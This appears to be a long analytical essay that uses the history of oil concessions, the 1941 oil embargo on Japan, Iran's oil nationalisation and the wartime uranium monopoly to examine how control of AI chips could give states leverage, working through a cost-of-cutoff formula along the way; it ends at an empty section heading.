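# Oil, uranium and rare earths as guides to the control of AI compute

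## Strategic resources, AI compute and the meaning of leverage

AI compute is the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a few firms in a few countries make those chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the chips abroad, and officials and commentators have often likened them to oil, uranium or the rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Each comparison rests on the assumption that whoever controls the supply can coerce other states. Control has only sometimes had that effect, and the effect has tended to wear off. When does control of a supply give power over other states, and how long does that power last?

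### Terms

A strategic resource is an input that matters greatly to a state's economy or military, has few substitutes and comes from suppliers who could stop delivering it. Platinum is an example. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Russia and South Africa have produced 90 per cent of it since 1990. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that closing it stops everything downstream. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging network banks use for international payments, is a chokepoint because a country whose banks lose access has trouble paying for almost anything from abroad.

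Leverage is the ability to change another party's policy by giving a resource, withholding it or threatening to withhold it. Giving matters as much as threatening. For example, the United States offered India commercial nuclear technology if India would join the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This is one of many cases in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a survey of how states use trade and finance for political ends.

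People use the word "embargo" for two different policies, coercion and denial. Coercion means withholding a resource to obtain a concession, after which supply resumes. During the Suez crisis of 1956, while speculators were attacking the pound, the United States threatened to sell sterling and block emergency loans to Britain unless it withdrew its troops from the canal, and Britain withdrew them. Denial means withholding a resource to keep the other side weaker, whatever it concedes. The United States and its allies did this to the Soviet Union through CoCom, a Cold War committee that listed nuclear, military and industrial goods its members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. Governments usually carry out denial through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad.

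Coercion and denial need different yardsticks. A coercer succeeds when the other side changes its policy, ideally before anyone has withheld anything. A government that practises denial is not waiting for an answer, and it succeeds for as long as the other side stays behind. Mixing the two is awkward, because a target that expects the supply to stay closed whatever it does has no reason to concede. (In the history of oil, "concession" also has a second sense: a contract giving a company exclusive rights to the oil of a territory for a fixed term in return for payments.)

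AI compute is produced in several stages. Nvidia and AMD design processors for sale, while Google and others design them for their own data centres. Few of these designers own factories. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, the making of circuits on silicon wafers, for the most advanced chips, followed by Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. An AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and these come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Fabrication in turn depends on lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns come from one Dutch company, ASML, which makes it an unusually clear chokepoint. Researchers also keep finding algorithms that do more with the same hardware.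 Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it rises when either improves.

### Who could more easily do without

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade gives countries power. Albert Hirschman, an economist who had escaped Nazi-occupied Europe, wrote it in 1941 and 1942 with Germany's pressure on its smaller neighbours in mind. He accepted that trade is voluntary and benefits both sides, but rejected the view that neither side therefore has power over the other. The two sides may gain unequally, and a country depends on its partner for whatever it would lose if the partner stopped trading. When one side would lose much more than the other, the side that would lose less can ask for something in return for continuing to trade.

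Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up two per cent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade ends, the small country must find new buyers for half its exports, while the neighbour must replace two per cent of its imports. Hirschman advised small countries to avoid concentrating their trade on any single great power. He devised an index of concentration to measure how far they followed this advice. It is now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and economists apply it mostly to firms.

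Political scientists kept this line of work alive while most economists dropped it, though economists have lately returned to it using bargaining theory. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, summarizes the approach as "linkage is leverage", meaning that a state ties one issue to another, and its bargaining power depends on what each side would be left with if the talks failed. Clayton and colleagues add a point that discussions of chips and minerals often skip. A target gives in only if complying would hurt it less than losing the supply, so the damage a cutoff would do limits what the supplier can demand. A supplier with moderate control may therefore win a small request, while one with near-total control may still fail if it asks for something the target values more than the whole trade, such as territory or the survival of its government.

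A dominant country can raise the ceiling by bundling threats or by targeting firms instead of governments. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that such a country gains when defiance on one matter triggers every threat in the bundle, for instance both suspension from the dollar system and a cutoff of semiconductors. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same economists, points out that a private firm is easier to coerce than its government because it takes less account of how giving in affects the rest of the economy.

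Other factors lower the limit on a supplier's leverage or keep its actual leverage well below that limit. Export controls shut a country's own producers out of a profitable market, and as Frieden observes, the goods a target needs most may be the ones that exporters earn most from. The target will believe the threat only if the government making it can withstand opposition from its own exporters. Pressure must also reach someone who can change the policy. If the army is blocking a concession, a loss that falls on farmers may achieve nothing. The target can also turn to another power, as President Nasser did when he moved closer to the Soviet Union after Washington withdrew its funding for Egypt's Aswan dam.

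If the threat of an embargo works, the target complies and the supplier never has to impose it. The embargoes on record therefore over-represent cases in which the threat had already failed, so counting their successes understates how much control of a supply can achieve.

### What makes a resource strategic

Hirschman measured a country's trade as a whole. For particular goods the argument has gone on since the 1950s without much agreement, partly because officials like to attach the word "strategic" to anything advanced or expensive. Ding and Dafoe, two scholars of international politics, propose a formula:

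**Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization**

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction, so firms or individual armed services, acting alone, will pay the asset too little attention. Nationalization here means the degree to which those outside effects favour one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. The three terms are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. An infantry platoon needs its M240 machine guns, but most states can build or buy them easily, so there is no externality. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, presents huge barriers to any competitor, but 35 nations share the project and will share whatever it yields, so the third term is zero.

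Ding and Dafoe single out three ways the externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, experience, scale or an early start creates barriers to newcomers. Their example is aircraft engines, where China's defence firms lagged behind the leading producers despite government support, because the research is so expensive and the learning takes so long. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset improves the rest of the economy in ways its builder cannot charge for. Between 1850 and 1890, American railroads helped workers relocate, let manufacturers produce on a larger scale and opened new channels for wholesale food, but the railroad companies captured only part of that value. The dependency logic covers goods that have no ready substitute and come from so few sources that an adversary could interrupt the supply. Germany entered the First World War needing nitrates for explosives, but Chile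 produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply and the British navy could block shipments to Germany.

Oil and computer chips both fit all three descriptions, which is one reason they are easy to compare. But only the dependency logic bears directly on leverage. Railroads were strategic for the United States in 1880, but nobody could have coerced the country by threatening to take them away. The logics can also conflict. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking equipment, when American firms held around half the world market. Refusing to sell it to China exploits a dependency, but it also costs those firms revenue, which they need a great deal of to stay ahead, and helps their competitors in Europe and Japan.

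Before the American chip controls of 2022, Ding and Dafoe thought that dependency received a disproportionate share of the attention given to AI. They considered the infrastructure logic, the slow spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, more important. They may well be right about the sources of long-run national strength. The question of what a supplier could extract by stopping deliveries is narrower and well suited to arithmetic.

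### The cost of a cutoff

A simple measure of dependence needs two numbers. One is *w*, the share of a buyer's spending on some input that goes to the supplier making the threat, or to that supplier and its allies together. The other is *s*, the elasticity of substitution: if the price of one version of the input rises by one per cent relative to another, *s* is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of the quantities they buy. A high *s* means the versions are close to interchangeable. When *s* is greater than 1, a complete cutoff multiplies the unit cost of the input by

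**(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*s* − 1))**

This expression is the basic building block of the measure of power in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. It follows from a standard description of how firms combine imperfect substitutes. In that description, the cost of one unit of the combined input, raised to the power 1 − *s*, is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. Cutting a supplier off is the same as making its price infinite. If *s* is above 1, its term then falls to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − *w* of its former size. Raising 1 − *w* to the power 1/(1 − *s*) gives the multiplier.

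| Share controlled (*w*) | Cost multiplier at *s* = 2 | Cost multiplier at *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

A factory might spend $100 on the input, $97 of it with the dominant supplier. If that supplier cut it off, getting the same service from the other suppliers would cost about $3,300 at *s* = 2. No factory would pay that, so it would use less of the input or shut down. At *s* = 5 the cost would be $240, and many businesses could survive that, though with difficulty.

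The multiplier depends on 1 − *w*, the share outside the supplier's control, so even a small competitor can greatly weaken a near-monopolist. When a supplier slips from 97 to 94 per cent, it loses few sales, but the alternative doubles in size and the multiplier at *s* = 2 halves, from 33 to 17. The same three-point slip from 60 to 57 per cent lowers the multiplier only from 2.5 to 2.3. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger offer the rule of thumb that the target must take almost whatever terms it gets at 95 per cent control but has meaningful options at 85 per cent. Those shares give multipliers of 20 and 6.7 at *s* = 2, which is consistent with the rule. At *s* = 5 the multipliers are only 2.1 and 1.6, so near-total control adds the most leverage when the input is hard to replace.

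A newcomer gains less power over buyers than the dominant supplier loses. At *s* = 2, a rival with a tenth of the market could raise a buyer's costs by only 11 per cent if it stopped supplying them. A buyer can therefore escape one supplier's control without coming under another's, at least while the second supplier stays small.

How much damage to one input harms an economy depends on how much the economy spends on the input and whether it has substitutes. If the input takes one per cent of all spending, and buyers keep that percentage fixed as prices change, a 33-fold rise in its unit cost raises total costs by about 3.6 per cent. If the input has no substitute, production stops, even if the input cost very little. Financial services are a small share of most countries' spending, yet Clayton and colleagues find them an important source of American power, because the United States and its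 allies control so much of the supply and because substitutes are poor. They set *s* at 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods and services. With 90 per cent control, those values give multipliers of 19 and 1.6.

Clayton and colleagues call those elasticities notoriously difficult to estimate. They also assume a buyer too small to affect world prices. A buyer the size of China or the United States would bid up the price of the remaining supply, and the other sellers might lack the capacity to serve it at any price, so the formula probably understates the shock to large targets. Still, its two ingredients look sound. *International Power* (2025), by Ernest Liu and David Yang, uses the same two to measure expected leverage. It averages the target's share of imports from the coercing country across sectors, giving more weight to sectors where the trade elasticity is low. Liu and Yang add that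 the target can threaten to retaliate, which fits Hirschman's point that dependence runs in both directions.

### Why leverage fades

Both numbers change over time, mostly to the supplier's disadvantage. In the first weeks of a cutoff, factories have machines and staff suited to one version of the input, and *s* may be very low. At 1 or below, the formula gives no finite answer, and production stops when the stocks run out. The value of *s* tends to rise as engineers adapt. Within a year or so they may have tested other suppliers, and given several years they can redesign the product. Price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent, is also small in the short run and larger in the long run. For a supplier with 97 per cent of the market, a rise in *s* from 2 to 5 cuts the multiplier from 33 to 2.4. If *s* stayed at 2, the supplier's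 share would have to fall below 60 per cent for the multiplier to fall as far.

Substitution here means replacing a withheld resource with other suppliers, other materials or designs that need less of it. Pressure itself leads to substitution. Germany made synthetic nitrogen when it could not import Chilean nitrates, and Ding and Dafoe note that without it Germany might have lost the First World War much earlier. Frieden adds two substitutes from Nazi Germany, polyurethane for rubber and methadone for opium. These examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and wartime governments will pay prices that peacetime industries will not. Still, they show that *s* depends partly on effort, and that a cutoff is a strong reason to make that effort.

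A barred buyer can get restricted goods more quickly through diversion, which means smuggling, resale, relabelling or shipment through third countries. Diversion lowers the share the supplier actually controls, even if official figures don't show it. The buyer pays middlemen a markup, but it is far smaller than a 33-fold increase.

Targets often start building alternatives before they are cut off. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, and Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. It is probably not the whole explanation, because China and India also kept buying Russian oil and gas. On chips, the same economists used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American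 export controls by spending more on domestic research, though that spending is not yet much evidence of results.

A supplier who wants to keep leverage therefore has a reason to use it sparingly. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a dominant country can benefit from committing to limit its demands, for example through international organisations, because customers who feel safe do not spend money on inferior alternatives. That advice suits coercion, where the supplier wants the trade to continue. A government that wants to deny a resource to a target cannot follow the advice towards that target, because withholding supply gives the target every reason to look for alternatives from the first day.

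## Oil concessions and Western control of oil, 1901 to 1972

For about seventy years, a few Western companies held concessions that let them decide how much oil left the Middle East. A concession was a contract that gave a company exclusive rights. The company paid for the search and bore the loss if it found nothing. If it found oil, it chose how much to produce and where to sell it, and it owed the government only what the contract specified. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares these contracts with the "sovereign AI" deals that technology firms now offer to governments.

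### The D'Arcy concession

In May 1901 William Knox D'Arcy, an Englishman who had made a fortune in Australian gold, obtained the first big oil concession in the Middle East. It covered all of Persia except five northern provinces, which he left out to avoid provoking Russia. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran* puts the area at 480,000 square miles and the term at sixty years. The Shah, who badly needed money, received £20,000 in cash, another £20,000 in shares and a promise of 16 per cent of annual net profits. D'Arcy paid no taxes or duties on his imports and exports. He alone could lay pipelines to the Persian Gulf, so anyone who found oil in the north could not have piped it there.

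The sixteen per cent share seems more reasonable given that earlier ventures in Persia had gone badly and most London financiers avoided the country. By 1905 D'Arcy had spent more than £225,000, could borrow no more and was discussing a sale with the French Rothschilds, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *D'Arcy, William Knox*. The Royal Navy, which expected to switch from coal to oil, put him in touch with Burmah Oil, a British company that could fund more drilling. Its drillers struck a large reservoir on 26 May 1908, when the backers were about to give up. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, took over the concession in 1909. In 1914 the British government bought 51 per cent of the company for £2.2 million and signed a secret contract for twenty years of naval fuel on very good terms.

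The concession did not define "net profits". A British official file, *F 80 File 82/34 I APOC Concession* in the Qatar Digital Library, describes the phrase as "open to various interpretations", and the company chose interpretations that suited it. It left out the profits of its foreign subsidiaries. It also deducted its discount to the Royal Navy, so Persia in effect helped pay for British warships' fuel. In 1931, when the Depression cut the company's profits by about 36 per cent, its accountants calculated a royalty 76 per cent smaller than the year before.

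Reza Shah cancelled the concession in November 1932 and, as his prime minister remembered it, had the file on the negotiations thrown into the stove. Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations, and the two sides settled in 1933. Iran, as Persia soon asked foreigners to call it, would get four gold shillings for every ton plus a share of dividends, and the company would give up about four-fifths of its territory. Iran's income rose from an average of 12.3 US cents a barrel to 21.5. In return the company got a 32-year extension, to 1993, which Iranian politicians later condemned as a sell-out. The British treasury still received more from Iranian oil than Iran did, taking £16.8 million in tax from the company in 1947 while Iran received £7.1 million.

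### The Red Line

Each concession gave its holders control of the oil in only one country. To hold up the world price, the companies also had to restrain each other, so in 1928 they made two agreements. One divided markets and set prices outside the United States. Fitzgerald (1991), in *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime*, reports that it eventually covered 85 per cent of crude production there and 90 per cent of refined product sales.

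The Red Line Agreement covered oil in the Middle East. Anglo-Persian, Royal Dutch-Shell, the French company CFP and a group of American firms each took 23.75 per cent of a consortium to produce Iraq's oil. The remaining 5 per cent went to Calouste Gulbenkian, an Armenian businessman with a claim from before the First World War. The partners promised to do all their oil business inside the former Ottoman Empire through this consortium, the Iraq Petroleum Company. They marked the boundary in red on a map.

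Joint ownership restrained supply because a partner that found a cheap new field inside the line had to share it with the others, and so could not use it to undercut them. The partners also sat on the same boards, where each could see how much the others planned to produce. In 1952 a staff report for the FTC, the American competition authority, described seven international companies linked by layers of jointly owned subsidiaries, and found that this concentration made agreements on price and output easier to reach and keep.

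The arrangement was vulnerable to companies that had not signed. Standard Oil of California, or Socal, found oil in Bahrain in 1932 and won a concession in eastern Saudi Arabia the next year. Socal had no sales network east of Suez, so it could enter Asian markets only by cutting prices. Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, thought it would be a mistake to let "even a small quantity of this crude" reach the market directly.

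From 1934 to 1936 the big companies tried to buy Socal out. A buyout would have required them to shut down some production elsewhere under their own market-sharing rules. The talks dragged on, partly because CFP, which sold nothing in Asia and had little to fear from a price war there, held out for concessions of its own. Socal instead partnered with the Texas Company, which had customers in Asia but too little crude, and each took half of the other's business in the region. The Red Line Agreement lasted until 1948, when Jersey Standard and another American partner bought into the Saudi concession.

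### The embargo on Japan, 1941

The American government made the most drastic use of oil in this period. It had far more oil under its own soil than any company held abroad, and in 1940 the United States produced 63 per cent of the world's petroleum. Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil and bought 75 to 80 per cent of those imports from American suppliers, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

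Japan had invaded China in 1937 and allied itself with Germany and Italy in 1940. When its troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese importers now needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their own dollars. Roosevelt meant to coerce Japan by letting some oil through under the threat of harsher measures, and he described the freeze as a noose that he could jerk "now and then". The published rules were consistent with this plan. *Embargo on Oil*, a dispatch of 1 August held by Papers Past, reported that they banned motor and aviation fuels but only capped other petroleum products at pre-war quantities.

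Officials turned the plan into a complete cutoff. Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury had wanted tougher sanctions for years, and their departments refused every Japanese application. Roosevelt learned of this in August, after meeting Churchill, and let it stand. The United States alone supplied roughly 70 per cent of Japan's oil. In the formula of the last section, with an elasticity of 2, losing that share multiplies the cost of oil by 3.3. Britain and the Netherlands had also frozen Japanese assets, which brought the lost share close to 90 per cent and the multiplier close to 10. For warships with oil-fired boilers the elasticity was much lower than 2, and the main question was how long Japan's stocks would last.

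Japan held enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought. The head of its planning board told an imperial conference on 6 September 1941 that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilians. To restore its oil imports, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. Its leaders suspected that Washington would next ask them to give up Manchuria.

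Even a total oil embargo was nowhere near enough to make Japan accept those terms. Accepting them meant giving up most of what Japan had fought for since 1937. Japan would also have remained as dependent on American oil as before, and Washington could have made the same threat again. Waiting would have weakened Japan too. Its navy had about 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners correctly projected from the two countries' building programmes that this would fall to 30 per cent by 1944. Japan's oil stocks therefore set a deadline, and Japan could replace American oil by seizing the Dutch fields. The attack on Pearl Harbor protected the flank of the advance on those fields.

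Historians disagree about whether Washington intended the full embargo. Record argues that bureaucrats seized control of policy, a move that made sense only as preparation for a war already thought inevitable. Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, argues that the embargo was deliberate, the last step of a policy that went back to the 1920s. In this account, the United States sold Japan oil to keep it dependent, then restricted supply in stages. American exports of crude and fuel oil to Japan fell from 21.2 million barrels in 1938 to 11.5 million in 1940. In December 1939, Washington recalled American oil engineers from Japan and stopped the transfer of technology for aviation fuel. Japan's attempt to make oil from coal, which relied on imported equipment, then failed badly.

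Lehmann's figures show that some denial began well before July 1941. They are weaker evidence on whether Roosevelt wanted a complete stop that summer, and the refused licences explain the stop without a long-standing plan. The figures also don't support the stronger claim that he goaded Japan into attacking, which the historian Robert Butow rejected on archival grounds in Prologue Magazine in 1996. But Roosevelt knew the risk. He had told his senior diplomats in October 1940 that an oil cutoff would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Japan captured the main fields there in early 1942, about seven months after the freeze. After that, the United States could deny Japan oil only by sinking the tankers that carried it home.

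### Iran's nationalisation, 1951 to 1954

The companies used their own power most openly against a seller, Iran. By the late 1940s Iran wanted half the profits from its oil, the share Venezuela already received from its own. In 1949 the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, offered terms that would have raised its payments for that year from £13.5 million to £22.9 million. The Iranian parliament did not approve the offer. In March 1951 it voted to nationalise the oil industry, and at the end of April Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign for nationalisation, became prime minister.

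Mosaddegh's oil advisers had assured him that the West could not replace Iranian oil and would have to accept his terms. But Iran produced only 664,000 barrels a day in 1950, about 6 per cent of the world total, which gave it little leverage. By the same formula, losing a supplier with 6 per cent of the market raises a buyer's costs by about 6 per cent at an elasticity of 2, and by less if other crude is an equally good substitute. Crude from large new fields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq replaced Iranian oil easily, and idle refineries in Western Europe made even the loss of Iran's large refinery at Abadan bearable.

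Iran now owned the wells and the refinery but had almost no tankers and no customers of its own. The companies controlled most of the tankers and most of the market outside the United States. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought what it regarded as stolen oil, and in 1952 the British authorities in Aden impounded the tanker *Rose Mary*, which was carrying Iranian oil. Meanwhile the American government exempted nineteen oil companies from antitrust law so that they could pool supplies and ships with a similar British committee. The shortage Mosaddegh was counting on never came. By 1952 Iran's production had fallen to 20,000 barrels a day, while world production had risen by 2.1 million, more than three times Iran's output in 1950.

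The boycott still failed to make Mosaddegh settle, and the offers improved as it went on. In August 1951 Britain proposed an even split of profits, with a foreign organisation running the industry. By February 1953 Britain and the United States were offering Iranian management, an American advance of $100 million against future oil, and compensation fixed by the International Court of Justice. Mosaddegh refused. He wrote later that even if the court had awarded only minimal compensation, foreign agents would have accused those who signed the agreement of treason. Encyclopaedia Iranica treats the refusal as a lost opportunity. It supports this judgement with BP's official history, which is not a neutral source, but the terms Mosaddegh refused were better for Iran than those it eventually got.

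A coup organised by the CIA and British intelligence removed Mosaddegh in August 1953, as the CIA has since acknowledged. The boycott had weakened him by emptying the treasury and splitting his supporters, but two years without oil income had not been enough to remove him.

Britain did not recover what it had lost either. Under the 1954 agreement, Iran kept formal ownership of its oil and received half the profits, while a consortium of foreign companies ran the fields. Anglo-Iranian held only 40 per cent of the consortium, five American companies held another 40 per cent, Royal Dutch-Shell 14 and CFP 6. By then, according to *Middle East Oil Crises Since 1973*, American companies also owned all the concessions in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia and half of Kuwait's. The United States had joined the boycott largely to protect its companies' profit-sharing deals elsewhere, and after it those companies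 were the largest owners of Middle Eastern oil.

### How control passed to the producing states

The even split had reached the Middle East at the end of 1950, when Aramco, the American-owned company in Saudi Arabia, agreed to give the kingdom half its profits. Much of the money came from American taxpayers, because Aramco paid the Saudi share as an income tax and could subtract it from its US tax bill. The companies agreed to share more revenue but kept control over output and price.

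New companies then offered better terms. Enrico Mattei, the head of Italy's state oil company ENI, resented his exclusion from the Iranian consortium. In 1957 he gave Iran's national oil company half the shares in a joint venture. The government took half the profits in tax, and its oil company took half of the rest, so Iran got 75 per cent. An American firm followed in 1958 with a cash bonus of $25 million and a promise to spend at least $82 million on exploration. In 1965 Shell, unlike the other majors, accepted a partnership of the same kind.

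In 1960, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, after the oil companies cut the official "posted" price on which they calculated their taxes. OPEC won little at first beyond an end to the cuts and some technical changes to royalties.

The break in Western control came in Libya, which had spread its concessions among many companies, including small ones with no other source of oil outside America. In 1970 Muammar Gaddafi's government, which had seized power the year before, ordered production cuts and pressed hardest on one of these small companies, Occidental Petroleum. Occidental asked Jersey Standard for replacement oil at close to cost, but Jersey Standard refused. In September Occidental agreed to a posted price 30 cents a barrel higher and a larger share of profits for the state, and the other companies in Libya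 soon followed. The timing helped Gaddafi because Libyan oil, a short voyage from Europe, was hard to replace while the Suez Canal, closed since 1967, and a pipeline across Syria were out of action.

In January 1971 the companies agreed to share oil with any one of them that Libya cut off, but by then the other exporters had seen what Libya had won. Under the Tehran agreement of February 1971, the Gulf states got 55 per cent of profits and about 35 cents more on the posted price. Under the Tripoli agreement of April, Libya got another 90 cents. The companies had hoped these terms would hold for five years.

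Governments soon wanted to own the oil itself. Algeria took 51 per cent of the French companies' holdings in February 1971, and Libya nationalised BP's share of its fields in December. In June 1972 Iraq nationalised the main fields of the Iraq Petroleum Company, the old Red Line consortium. Iraq fared better than Iran had in 1951. The Soviet Union had helped it to develop other fields, and France accepted a separate deal under which CFP kept buying Iraqi oil. Iran took over its industry in 1973, after warning the consortium that it would not renew the 1954 agreement. MEED's *A new world energy order* notes that by 1980 foreign companies owned no oil fields in Iraq, Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

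### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, gave the best-known explanation of this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), where he called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests, it holds most of the advantages. It has the money and the skills, it can go to another country, and nobody knows whether the project will make a profit. The government therefore offers generous terms. Once the company has built wells and pipelines, it cannot take them elsewhere. If the project succeeds, the risk that justified those terms is gone, and a new government sees only a foreigner with large profits. Meanwhile, local engineers and officials learn how the business works, and rival companies offer to run it for less. The government then reopens the contract, and the company usually accepts the new terms.

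Suppose an oil field earns $40 million a year and costs $10 million to run, leaving $30 million to divide between the company and the government. Before drilling, the company insists on $15 million a year to cover its outlay and the risk of finding nothing. After drilling, it can't recover that outlay by leaving, so it is better off staying for any profit at all. The government can then raise its share from $15 million towards $30 million.

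D'Arcy's concession follows this course quite closely, from the borrowed money of 1905 to the cancellation of 1932. But in 1951 the theory would have predicted an Iranian victory. Anglo-Iranian had sunk decades of capital in the country, including the refinery, and had no means of taking it away. It could shut Iran out of the market because it and its allies still controlled tankers, refineries and customers elsewhere. An investor's power wears out only for the stages of the business that it has placed within the government's reach. (Skills mattered as well, though less than one might expect, since Iran could have hired foreign technicians if it had been able to sell the oil.)

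Manufacturing fits the theory worse than mining and oil do. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on the subsidiaries of American manufacturers in developing countries and found that the investor's power did not inherently decline. A factory that depends on its parent for each new generation of technology, or for access to export markets, loses much of its value when a government seizes it. The parent contributes something new every few years, and the two sides then bargain again. Even in oil, a company can pay more to keep its concession longer, as Anglo-Persian did in 1933 when it agreed to higher royalties in exchange for a 32-year extension.

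The dates also fit poorly with Vernon's argument. If each bargain weakened as its own investment aged, the oldest concessions should have been rewritten first. Libya began exporting oil only in 1961, yet it forced companies to accept higher terms before Kuwait or Saudi Arabia did, where companies had been producing since before 1950. Within about three years, governments rewrote old and new contracts alike. A change in the whole market explains this better than the age of individual projects. In 1951, wells in Texas and around the Gulf could replace Iran's lost output. By the spring of 1972, Texas regulators, who had held wells below capacity for decades, were letting them run at full rate. When Arab governments imposed their embargo in 1973, the United States had almost no spare oil to send its allies.

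## The American uranium and nuclear monopoly, 1943 to the 1970s

American officials set out to control the world's uranium in 1943, two years before they tested an atomic bomb. They wanted to keep the Soviet Union from getting any ore, so they did not offer it ore in return for concessions. From the 1950s the United States took almost the opposite approach with enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear power stations, selling it to friendly countries that accepted conditions.

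### Why ore looked like a sound basis

An atomic bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and engineers must separate it from the rest, which is nearly all uranium-238. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Both routes start with natural uranium, so a country without ore could not build a bomb.

Rich ore also seemed to be very rare. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, knew of only three substantial sources. His *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) lists the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau, of which the Congo was by far the largest and richest. The best ore from the Congo's Shinkolobwe mine was about 65 per cent uranium oxide, while Colorado's was well under 1 per cent. The Congo supplied between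 two-thirds and three-quarters of the uranium the project acquired, Colorado about a seventh and Canada most of the rest. Groves drew on the Congo first so that North America would still have its own ore after the war.

The only other well-known mine was at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, where the Curies got the ore for their work on radium. Germany held it until 1945. The small number of known mines was poor evidence of how much ore existed, because hardly anyone had searched for uranium. Mining companies wanted the radium found with it and sold the uranium cheaply to colour glass and pottery.

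### The Combined Development Trust

Groves began with a secret survey of uranium sources. His staff set up a front company that posed as a mining firm interested in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium. Between 1943 and 1946, the company reviewed the published literature on uranium and examined sites in more than 36 American states and some twenty foreign countries (Nuclear Museum, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014).

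In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to buy up what the survey found outside their own territory. Groves chaired it, and each government put in half of its $25 million fund. Tens of millions of dollars for the survey and the purchases passed through Groves's personal bank account to keep Congress from finding out.

The largest purchase was from Belgium. A letter of 26 September 1944 from Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, sets out the terms. The Trust would buy ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and Britain and the United States would have first refusal on all the Congo's uranium until ten years after that contract ended. In return, Belgium got help reopening the mine and a promised share in any commercial use of the energy. The seller also wanted protection against a fall in the dollar. American law barred a clause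 tying the price to gold, so the United States paid a 15 per cent premium on its share instead.

The Trust pursued uranium in Portugal. It also pursued thorium, which a reactor can turn into another bomb material, in Brazil and the Indian state of Travancore. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record Groves telling the British, American and Canadian officials who oversaw the Trust that it sought exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. He also wanted to mine the rich ore as fast as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years. The officials approved, at least until the powers reached some wider arrangement.

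Groves summed up the Trust's position on 3 December 1945, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. The often-repeated claim that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium comes from this letter. But the figure covers only output from countries already producing, and the letter gives much lower figures for poorer ores.

| Kind of supply | Trust countries | Others |
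|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits, ready for early development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits, ten or more years away, if cost is no object | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |

With an elasticity of 2, the formula for the cost of a cutoff gives multipliers of 33, 2.5 and 1.5 for those three shares. Groves saw the weakness, writing that complete control was impossible and that the Soviet Union could not use its poor ores unless "costs of production are completely disregarded". The Soviet Union did largely disregard those costs.

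The formula also applies to a buyer who compares prices and needs a steady supply, but a first bomb takes a fixed and fairly small amount of uranium. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, about 6 per cent of what the Belgian contract alone covered. The Trust's market share therefore mattered less than whether the Soviet Union could obtain a few hundred tons from anywhere.

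### Where the Soviet Union found its ore

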